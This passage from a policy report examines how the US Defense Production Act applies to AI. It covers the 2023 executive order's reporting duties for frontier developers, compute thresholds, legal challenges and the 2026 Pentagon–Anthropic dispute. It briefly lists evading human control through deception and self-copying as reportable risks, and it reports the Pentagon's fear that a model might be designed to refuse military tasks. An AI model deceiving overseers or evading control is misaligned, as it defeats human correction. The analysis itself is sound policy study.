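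For fiscal year 2027, the Department of Defense requested about $30.4 billion in Defense Production Act funding, nearly 100 times what Congress appropriated the year before, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The request includes $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic and critical materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions.

The department is unlikely to get the money easily. About $30 billion of it depends on a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. House appropriators called relying on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated" in their report on the annual defense bill, according to the government technology site MeriTalk. The Senate Appropriations Committee proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the department's wider reconciliation request into ordinary annual spending, but it isn't clear how much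 of that, if any, would go to the Act. Congress hasn't settled the annual budget either, and the government is running on a stopgap law until 11 December.

### What has reached AI's supply chain

Of the Act's spending, the money for electricity is the most closely related to AI. Trump cited AI's power needs when he justified the coal program, and the Department of Energy's *Defense Production Act Title III Project Selections* mentions data centers in one of its twelve descriptions of coal projects. That project, at the Sooner plant in Oklahoma, will receive $22.5 million toward replacing a control system so old that the plant's operator buys spare parts on eBay. The description lists data centers, factories and refineries among the large new customers that have changed the region's demand for power. The coal plants supply everyone on their grids, so the money helps AI only to the extent that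 data centers use their electricity.

Grid equipment would probably help data centers more directly, but a large recent offer of federal money for it comes from outside the Act. In October 2026, the Department of Energy used a separate supply chain program to offer $237 million for expanding domestic production and reuse of grid components, as T&D World describes in *DOE Launches $237M Grid SCALED Initiative to Boost Domestic Supply Chains*. Full applications aren't due until February 2027.

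The link with critical minerals is even looser. Data centers contain rare-earth magnets, for example in hard drives and cooling fans, but so do missiles and electric cars. An investment in MP Materials helps the companies that make any of these.

Title III has a longer history with chips, though not the kind that train AI models. In 2002, Congress let the government spend up to $106 million to address a shortage of radiation-hardened electronics, which keep working in space or near a nuclear explosion, and in 2003 it raised the limit to $200 million. The government could use Title III to support AI chips, circuit boards, or *packaging*, the step that connects finished chips to memory and to each other. But an advanced chip factory costs more than $10 billion, over thirteen times what the Fund can carry from one year to the next. Congress used a separate law, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022,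 to subsidize new chip factories.

None of the awards to MP Materials, the coal plants or the export terminal went to a company that trains AI models. To pay such a company under section 303, a president would normally have to find that the industry couldn't provide the technology in time without help. That finding would be hard to justify while private investors are putting so much money into AI, but the president could waive it in an emergency.

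The Department of Defense has asked for far more money for AI outside the Act than through it. Its reconciliation request includes $46 billion for AI infrastructure that the government would own, about 50 percent more than everything it requested for the Defense Production Act.

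## What did the 2023 executive order make AI developers report?

When Joe Biden applied the Act to AI developers in 2023, he didn't buy anything from them or pay them to expand. He made them answer questions. On 30 October 2023 he signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Section 4.2 of the order contained the reporting requirement, which Commerce carried out under section 705, the Act's information power. (Whether the Act allowed this is a separate question.)

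### Who had to report, and on what

The order, published in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose the requirement. It applied to any company developing a potential "dual-use foundation model", or showing an intent to develop one. The order defined this as a model that:

- learns from broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and is useful for many different purposes; and
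- performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or would do so after easy modifications.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model with the underlying ability to do these tasks met the definition even if it had safeguards to block them.

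These companies had to report three things on an ongoing basis:

- **Training.** They had to describe current and planned work on such models, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers.
- **Model weights.** They had to state who owned and possessed the weights, and what physical and digital security protected them.
- **Red-teaming.** They had to hand over test results and describe what they had done to meet safety objectives.

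A fourth requirement covered hardware and applied more widely than the others. Any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report the cluster's location and total computing power. A cloud company could therefore have to report even if it had never trained a model itself.

Section 4.2 also required Commerce to propose rules making American cloud companies report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Biden based this part on a national emergency over cyberattacks declared in 2015, rather than on the Act.

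### No approval and no safety standard

A developer could continue training after filing its report, because Section 4.2 gave Commerce no power to approve a training run, delay a release or reject a security plan. The section also set no minimum level of security, so a developer that protected its model weights poorly could comply by describing that protection accurately.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency within Commerce, was supposed to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, developers had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy or spread itself. The order didn't require developers to run these tests, so one that had never tested whether its model could help make a biological weapon had no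 results to report. Developers also had to describe their measures "to meet safety objectives", but the order didn't say what the objectives were.

Disclosure can still affect what a company does. Few executives would want to tell the government in writing that they had skipped an obvious test. The government could also use what it learned to justify stronger measures later, under the Act or another law.

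### The thresholds

A definition based on dangerous abilities is hard to apply to a model that doesn't exist yet. The order therefore told Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting, and supplied temporary ones based on computing power. Commerce's proposed rule of September 2024 would have changed some of them:

| | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
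| Most models | More than 10^26 operations in training | The same |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training | The same, but in a separate survey |
| Clusters: peak speed | 10^20 operations a second | More than 10^20 operations a second |
| Clusters: network | Over 100 gigabits a second, within a single data center | Over 300 gigabits a second, with no mention of a single data center |

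The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example is right at the cluster threshold if each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. At full speed, it would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, compared with 29 days at 40% of its peak.

With a list of these clusters, the government would know where a developer could train a reportable model within about a month. A cluster half the threshold size wouldn't be on the list, but running at 40% of its peak speed, it could finish the same training run in about 58 days. The developer would still have to report the model, but the government would have no cluster report to check it against.

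The network condition separates a cluster from a building full of unrelated computers. During training, the chips constantly exchange results, so they need very fast connections. The order covered machines that were "transitively connected", so if machine A connects to machine B, and B to C, all three belong to the same cluster. But it covered only machines in a single data center, so two sites with 60,000 chips each would both have been exempt even if a developer used them together. The proposed rule left out the words about a single data center, which might have extended the requirement to such sites if the links between them were fast enough.

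Commerce also proposed a standard way to count operations. The rule would have counted multiplying two numbers and adding a third, a common step in training, as two operations. It would also have ignored *sparsity*, a feature that lets some chips skip multiplications by zero. Chipmakers often advertise the higher speeds it makes possible. Without such rules, two companies could report very different numbers for the same cluster.

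The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, so it could apply to much smaller organizations. A thousand chips running at 40% of the same peak speed would reach 10^23 operations in under three days. At the price assumed earlier, two dollars per chip per hour, the run would cost about $140,000. A university lab might be able to afford that, but not the roughly $140 million that a run of 10^26 operations would cost. The order didn't explain the lower number, but presumably its drafters thought a small model trained on genetic data could be dangerous in ways that a small chatbot couldn't.

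The biological threshold also fits poorly with the order's own definition. A model trained mainly on DNA sequences might have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters, and its data might not be broad. But the temporary conditions applied to "any model" above the relevant threshold, so such a model probably had to be reported until Commerce replaced those conditions.

### Which models crossed the line?

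A common rule of thumb is that training a model that uses all of its parameters all the time takes about six operations per parameter for each *token* (a word or part of a word) in its training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would therefore take 1.2 × 10^25 operations, about an eighth of the threshold. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^26, which exceeds the threshold.

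Almost no model had reached the reporting threshold when the reporting began. In September 2024, the Commerce Department wrote that the threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use", citing a tracker of large models by the research group Epoch AI. The reporting requirement applied mainly to the next generation of models, so its coverage of planned training was especially important.

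Training compute is a rough guide to danger. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* calls it "a screen, not a definition of risk". It is practical because a developer can measure it, knows it before training starts and needs expensive hardware to reach the threshold. But a developer could plan a run to stop just short of 10^26 operations. Better training methods also produce the same abilities with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models. And a developer can add new abilities after the main training run with relatively little extra computing. The order partly addressed these problems by telling Commerce to update the conditions regularly.

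### The first survey and the proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. Boak (2024) reported the new requirement three days later in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*.

One survey couldn't provide the ongoing reports that the order called for. On 11 September, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). It would have worked as follows:

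1. Every quarter, a company would email the bureau if it was carrying out a training run or acquiring a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to do so within six months.
2. The bureau would send the company detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. It would have seven days to answer any follow-up questions, though it could ask for longer.
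4. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

A developer that decided in March to start a large training run in September would have had to notify the bureau by 15 April, about five months before training began. But if it decided in late April to start in May, its next notification wouldn't have been due until 15 July, and a 29-day run could have finished by then. The government would therefore have learned about hasty projects, which might well be riskier, much later than carefully planned ones.

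The bureau also wanted to ask for "other information" about the safety and reliability of the models, and about any activities or risks that raised national security concerns. It presented this addition as one of the order's requirements, but section 4.2 doesn't include it. The addition would have let the bureau ask about a new danger without first writing a new rule.

The proposed rule defined "company" broadly, including nonprofits, universities and research centers. It covered American citizens and permanent residents, organizations set up under US law (including their foreign branches) and anyone located in the United States. A foreign company training a model abroad on its own machines would not have had to report.

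The reporting requirements would have affected very few companies. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 exceeded the thresholds, all of them technology companies with plenty of resources. It expected the paperwork to take 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

Commerce said it wanted the information to learn which models were reliable and secure enough for military equipment, and whether the defense industry needed to prepare for enemies using such models to develop weapons. It also wanted to know whether the government should act to "stimulate development of dual-use foundation models". The reports could therefore have supported a decision to speed up AI development as easily as one to make it safer.

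### What became of the reports

The public knows very little about what developers told the government. Section 705 bars officials from publishing confidential business information collected this way, unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense. At least some companies evidently replied to the January survey, because Commerce referred in the Federal Register to companies that had completed it. But Commerce didn't name them, say how many there were or summarize their answers.

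Commerce didn't mention any refusals in that notice either. The omission is only weak evidence that everyone complied, since an agency proposing a new rule has little reason to discuss a dispute over an old survey. A developer could also have answered late or left things out without anyone outside the government knowing. A court case over a refusal would have been much harder to keep secret.

Almost eight months after sending the survey, Commerce still thought that the number of companies above the thresholds might be zero. This is a small clue that the early answers were probably more about plans and security than about test results for finished models above 10^26 operations.

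Public comment on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024, a little over three months before the change of administration. Commerce appears never to have finalized the rule, and a proposed rule isn't binding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This was just under a year after the first survey.

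Trump revoked the instruction to collect reports, but not the authority to collect them. Section 705 of the Act still grants that authority, and Obama's 2012 order still delegates it. Commerce already uses it to survey other industries that matter to the military. It could presumably send AI developers another questionnaire without a new executive order, as long as the Act remained in force.

### The voluntary framework and the state laws

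The federal government now relies on cooperation. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order doesn't mention the Defense Production Act. It told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed up to 90 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New executive order marks a shift toward hands on AI oversight* (2026), but the White House withdrew the draft in May after Trump reportedly worried that it would hold back American companies competing with China.

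The new framework selects models by ability instead of training compute. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Testing avoids some of the problems with a fixed number of operations, but the framework could miss a model whose only dangerous ability was its knowledge of biology. The framework also gives officials access to the model itself, whereas Biden's order gave them the developer's account of it.

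The 2026 order states that it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". Outsiders can't easily check this because the administration hadn't published the framework by mid-October. An official had said in August that it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) notes that it remained unclear which models the framework covered.

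A second voluntary arrangement, the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September, deals with how the companies supervise themselves. They agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Biden also started with voluntary pledges, in July 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write those pledges, told Sanger that the 2023 order followed because officials recognized that pledges alone wouldn't be enough (*Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, 2026). Buchanan has since consulted for Anthropic and other companies.

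Mandatory reporting now comes from the states. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, New York generally gives them 72 hours, and Illinois adds independent audits.

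New York's law uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as Biden's order but expressly counts later fine-tuning and other modifications toward the total, as the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains. Developers above the threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and register with the state by 1 January 2027. New York expects OpenAI and Anthropic to register, which implies that both have at least started training a model above the threshold, which almost no model had crossed in 2024.

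New York's law requires a developer to publish a report on a model by the time it deploys the model, whereas Biden's order required a confidential report when the developer was still planning the training. A developer that keeps a model for its own use may never have to publish the deployment report, although New York also requires large developers to submit regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

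Congress could still create a national requirement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to expand the reporting of safety incidents. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict and make developers disclose when they use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement.

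## Did the Act authorize the reporting requirement?

Biden's order told Commerce to act in accordance with the Defense Production Act but didn't name the section that let the government demand reports from AI developers. Commerce relied on section 705. The choice of section matters because a president can't create new duties for private companies just by signing an order. *The AI Executive Order*, a note on the reporting requirement by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the power has to come from the Constitution or from Congress, but leaves open whether the Act provided that power.

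The Act probably authorized most of what Commerce asked for. The government's position was weaker on reports with no end date and on questions with little connection to defense.

### What section 705 allows

Section 705, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president get information from "any person" and do so "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He can:

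- require reports, which include answers to a survey;
- require companies to keep records;
- inspect books, records, premises and property; and
- take sworn testimony.

The President can use these powers as far as is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act. In 2003, Congress added that the powers include gathering information for "industry studies" of whether American industry can support the national defense.

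If a company defies a subpoena, the government can ask a federal court to order it to comply, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Willfully withholding required information is also a crime, with the same maximum penalty as disobeying a rated order (a $10,000 fine and a year in prison).

The section also protects companies. Its confidentiality rule covers anything a company asks officials to keep confidential, and it has kept the AI reports out of public view. An official who willfully breaks the rule faces the same penalty as a company that withholds information. The rule probably doesn't stop Commerce from showing a developer's reports to the Pentagon. An older version expressly barred officials from sharing certain price-control records with most other agencies, but Congress removed that wording in 1992.

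Before using the power, the government must define the scope and purpose of its inquiry and make sure that no "Federal or other responsible agency" already has adequate data. Commerce could easily meet the second condition for frontier models in 2023, but it might be a little harder now. A developer could argue that the National Security Agency already learns enough from the voluntary testing framework, or that New York will learn enough from its new law.

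Section 705 also gives the president this power for two years after the Act expires. But the U.S. Code refers readers to the Act's general expiry clause for the section's own end date, so a developer could dispute whether the extra two years still apply.

### Commerce's ordinary surveys

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security mostly uses section 705 to survey industries that matter to the military. Another agency, such as the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security or NASA, typically requests these surveys. According to the Federal Register, most of the surveys cover employment, finances, suppliers, production, research and competition, and some include a few unusual questions for a particular industry.

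In November 2026, for example, the bureau and the Pentagon began a survey of about 500 manufacturers involved in 3D printing. Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wants to know why approving printed parts for military use costs so much and takes so long. The Pentagon plans to use the answers to set common standards and decide where to invest. The trade article *The Pentagon and Commerce Department Solicit AM Data Nationwide* predicts that companies will comply, if only because refusing would hurt their business with the Pentagon.

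Commerce has surveyed AI before. The bureau last assessed the American AI sector in 1994, according to *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, an Institute for Law & AI paper by Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024).

### The case for the mandate

The government could first point to the Act's broad wording. Section 705 explicitly mentions reports, applies to anyone and lets the president judge what is necessary or appropriate. It doesn't require a shortage, a military contract or a national emergency. Some critics objected that AI was not a national emergency, but Bullock and colleagues point out that the section requires, at most, that the information be relevant to national defense.

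Commerce explained that relevance in its proposed rule of September 2024. Makers of aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, satellites and radar already use AI, as do developers of software that protects military networks. Frontier models could improve all of these products, and other countries are trying to use them the same way. The Act itself treats the international competitiveness of American industry as part of that industry's ability to support national defense.

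Commerce could then connect each type of report to a defense need, such as the supply of models the military wanted or the security and reliability of models it might use.

The third argument was precedent. Alan Estevez, who ran the bureau, said the reporting requirement would build on the bureau's "long history conducting defense industrial base surveys", according to Mondaq's *US Government Proposes Reporting Requirements* (2024).

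### Is safety part of production?

Bullock and colleagues report that Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbying groups questioned the order's legality. One critic told Politico that the Act is about production and not restriction.

Mehra (2025) develops this objection in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. She argues that presidents have traditionally used the Act to get more of a tangible product, such as weapons, minerals or masks. AI was not in short supply, and the order sought "abstract knowledge" about it. She concedes that section 705 is broad and would give a president "significant discretion" over reports from AI developers. But the section ties that discretion to administering the Act, and she thinks preventing the misuse of AI is a different purpose.

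Bullock and colleagues reply that testing a product for safety is part of making it. They note that Commerce used section 705 in 2018 to survey the suppliers of the C-17, a military transport plane. More than ten pages of the survey report cover what the suppliers paid for physical security and cybersecurity. If Commerce can ask an aircraft supplier how it protects its designs, it can presumably ask a developer how it protects its model weights.

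This reply seems right for most of what developers had to report. A survey of explosives makers wouldn't be much use to the military if it covered how many explosives they could produce but not how often those explosives went off by accident.

Mehra's own proposals also narrow her objection. She thinks a president could lawfully use the Act to require developers "to evaluate and train their AI models" to counter enemy cyberattacks. That would go further than Biden's order, which didn't require developers to run any tests. She also expects that courts would defer to an order that made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities because of foreign threats. Her main complaint is therefore about Biden's reasons. She wants a clear connection, or "nexus", between each requirement and a specific defense need. She takes this test from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, an appeals court case about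 a different statute that gave the president similarly broad discretion.

Biden's stated reasons were only loosely tied to national defense. Mehra quotes passages about discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs, though most of these come from the order's general statements of policy rather than from section 4.2, which contained the reporting requirement. But section 4.2 gave its aim as the availability of safe and reliable AI, "including for the national defense", and "including" implies that Biden had other purposes as well.

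Commerce's explanation in September 2024 was much more closely tied to defense. But it came almost eight months after the first survey, and a court might have asked whether Commerce had the same reasons in January. Commerce could have pointed to whatever explanation it gave the companies at the time, but it doesn't appear to have published the survey.

### When does a survey become regulation?

Critics could also reasonably object that the requirement was supervision rather than a survey. Commerce plans to survey about 500 companies on 3D printing, but it wanted quarterly reports from no more than about 15 AI companies. A company that trained a single reportable model would have had to keep writing to the bureau for almost two more years.

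Bullock and colleagues think the other objections to the mandate are weak, but they take this one more seriously. They describe past surveys as snapshots of an industry and call Biden's use of section 705 in peacetime "unusual by historical standards". They also note that President George H. W. Bush objected even to ordinary peacetime surveys. When he signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, he said collecting such data would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in American businesses.

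Bush's objection is weaker than it once was, because Congress expressly approved industry studies eleven years later and didn't limit them to wartime. The small number of companies surveyed isn't much of a problem either, because so few can afford to train frontier models that any survey of those that do will be small.

A reporting requirement with no end date is harder to defend as a survey, but section 705 covers more than surveys. The president can act "by regulation" and can require people to keep records, which is usually a continuing duty. Under the 2003 amendment, the power "includes" industry studies but is not limited to them. Commerce also had a practical reason to require repeated reports, because a single report on frontier AI goes out of date within months.

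Mehra, by contrast, argues that collecting information only on the largest models suggests officials were preparing to regulate them, a purpose outside the Act. But the largest models are also the ones the military would most want to use or most need to defend against, so the thresholds alone don't show which purpose Commerce had. A court would have learned more about that purpose from the questions Commerce asked.

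The requirement also had a more technical problem under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which bars the government from penalizing anyone for ignoring a questionnaire that the White House budget office hasn't approved. Commerce planned to use its existing approval for industry surveys, which describes the ordinary questions about staff, finances and suppliers and allows for "a few non-standard questions". A quarterly questionnaire about cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-copying models would have consisted mostly of non-standard questions, so a developer that Commerce tried to punish could have argued that the approval didn't cover the questionnaire. Commerce could have fixed this by getting a new approval.

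### The major questions doctrine and the tariffs ruling

Under the *major questions doctrine*, courts want clear authorization from Congress before they accept a claim of vast executive power. In *West Virginia v. EPA*, a 2022 case about power plants, the Supreme Court considered the history, breadth, and economic and political significance of the power the EPA claimed.

Mehra thinks a court might apply the doctrine to Biden's order. She argues that developers would need to spend heavily on compliance, and that reporting might delay new products and put American companies at a disadvantage. She cites the 694 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2024 as evidence of political significance.

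These are fairly weak signs of a major question. Commerce expected the paperwork to take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year. Even at an assumed $300 an hour, that would cost $1.5 million, or about 1% of the price assumed earlier for a single training run of 10^26 operations. Developers also didn't need the government's approval to train or release a model. The state bills show that AI is politically important, but not that a confidential questionnaire about it is. Mehra's best evidence on this point is probably that the mandate was new, because the court does consider whether the government has used a power in the same way before.

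The Supreme Court returned to the doctrine on 20 February 2026 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president "regulate" importation after declaring an emergency. The court held, by six votes to three, that the power to regulate importation doesn't include the power to impose tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress would have granted such a power "clearly and with careful constraints", according to the law firm Dorsey.

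Three of the six justices, Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined only the part of the opinion that interpreted the statute's text and context. Because the part on major questions had only three votes, it isn't binding precedent.

Roberts's discussion of the major questions doctrine still matters for the Defense Production Act. "There is no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes," he wrote, in a passage that Reason (2026) quotes. He added that a connection with foreign affairs doesn't make the doctrine inapplicable either. Mehra had suggested that a president could largely avoid the doctrine by presenting an AI reporting order as a response to foreign threats. At least three justices would probably reject that as a general way to avoid it. Mehra had also been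 unsure whether the doctrine, which courts had mainly applied to agencies, would apply to a president's own orders. These three justices applied it to a power that Congress had given directly to the president.

The major questions doctrine may have more support on the court than the vote in the tariffs case suggests. All six justices in the majority in *West Virginia v. EPA* took part in the tariffs case, and three of them dissented. A justice who thinks the doctrine doesn't invalidate a tariff might still apply it to domestic rules for AI developers.

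The part of the ruling that binds lower courts is more favorable to a reporting requirement. The government lost because the statute didn't mention tariffs and the court wouldn't interpret a general verb to include them. Section 705 does mention reports, and it sets limits on requiring them, including the confidentiality rule and the duty to define the purpose of an inquiry. A court would still have to decide whether a given report served the Act's purposes, but not whether Congress meant to let the president require reports at all.

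The ruling is a bigger threat to more ambitious uses of the Act, such as invoking the vague allocation power to decide which companies may train frontier models. The economic stakes would be much higher, and Congress never mentioned such a use.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. A developer could have argued that the mandate forced it to express views about the dangers of its own products. Whether training a model is itself protected speech is a separate dispute. The compelled-speech argument was not prominent in the debate over the order. Mehra's brief relies on the statute and the separation of powers, and Morrison Foerster's note addresses only whether the president had the authority to compel the disclosures.

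The argument looks weak as a challenge to the whole mandate. Companies routinely give the government facts about their taxes, workplaces and products, and courts generally tolerate demands for facts more than demands for opinions. The location of a computing cluster and the result of a test that a developer has already run are both facts. The confidentiality rule also helps the government, because a developer didn't have to put a warning on its product or repeat an official message in public.

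The argument is stronger against open-ended questions, such as those the proposed rule would have let Commerce ask about national security risks. A developer might have had to give an opinion on a disputed subject, such as whether its next model could escape human control. Commerce could have reduced the problem by asking only what the developer had tested and found.

### Which parts were on firm ground?

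No court appears to have ruled on the reporting requirement. Nobody had sued by July 2024, according to Bullock and colleagues, and Trump revoked the order six months later. The few companies that had to report had the clearest right to sue, but they had little reason to publicly fight the government over a confidential survey. Many leading developers had already promised to share some of the same information voluntarily.

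The parts of the mandate would probably have fared differently in court:

| Requirement | Legal footing | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| List of large computing clusters | Firm | It measures industrial capacity, which is what Commerce's surveys are for |
| One-time survey on training plans, model weights and security | Firm | It resembles earlier surveys, including the one on the C-17 |
| Results of tests already run | Fairly firm | The results bear on military use and on threats from enemies, though critics see product safety as a separate purpose |
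| Quarterly reports with no end date | Uncertain | The text allows reports "by regulation", but Commerce's past surveys were snapshots |
| "Other information" about safety and risks | Depends on the question | A question about attacks on the power grid fits the Act much better than one about biased hiring software |

A president who wanted to revive the mandate could make it easier to defend in court by explaining the defense purpose of each question and setting an end date for the reports. Section 705 would be a much weaker basis for requiring developers to act on the risks they reported, because it is a power to collect information. A rule that made a developer fix a model or delay its release would need some other legal authority.

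## Can the government force a developer to supply or change a model?

In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act for much more than collecting information. It wanted Anthropic to supply its AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on excluding two uses. The government never carried out the threat, so no court has decided whether it could have. The government could probably have made Anthropic put the military's requests first. Making Anthropic drop its contractual limits would have been a close case, and making it retrain Claude would have been much harder to defend.

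### How the dispute began

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the military has had its own versions, called Claude Gov, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms for military work were looser than its commercial terms and permitted, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of the lawsuits that followed.

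In fall 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every Pentagon contract for AI services, requiring "any lawful use" language. Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth gave officials 180 days to add it.

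Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also thought AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law didn't anticipate. If so, a promise to stay within the law wouldn't protect Americans much. The company also objected on moral grounds, saying that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

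Hegseth called these concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who traded contract drafts with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. A commander under attack might not have time for that call. But the Pentagon could have bought from the other suppliers Hegseth mentioned, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

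### The ultimatum and the lawsuits

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said he would declare Anthropic a *supply-chain risk*, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. On 26 February Amodei publicly refused, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the terms.

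At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and told military contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic. He made the designation formal on 3 March, using two procurement laws.

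The government appears never to have issued an order against Anthropic under the Defense Production Act. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed Trump's post, Hegseth's post and the formal designation, and it mentioned the Act only as something Hegseth had threatened to use. In June, the Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on two newer Anthropic models and lifted them 18 days later, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing paper for Congress by Harris and Cho. Export controls rest on laws other than the Defense Production Act.

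Hegseth's post is the closest the government came to ordering Anthropic to supply anything. He wrote that the company "will continue to provide" its services during the six-month transition, but he cited no law that required it to. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful. Neither man had to find a legal basis for compelling the company, because Anthropic had already offered to help with the transition.

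Because Hegseth had used two laws, Anthropic challenged him in two courts, and the results differed:

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |
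| Does a supplier need a bad motive to be a risk? | Yes | No |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. She also found that it should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond.

The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. In September, the majority accepted the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks. The two judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but thought intentions didn't matter under the 2018 law. The dissenting judge read that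 law as requiring malicious intent, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the September ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

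Neither court had to decide what the Defense Production Act would have allowed. The answer depends on what Hegseth would have ordered, which could have ranged from faster service to a new model.

### Priority access to the existing service

The mildest order would have told Anthropic to answer the Pentagon's requests first, which the priority power fairly clearly allows.

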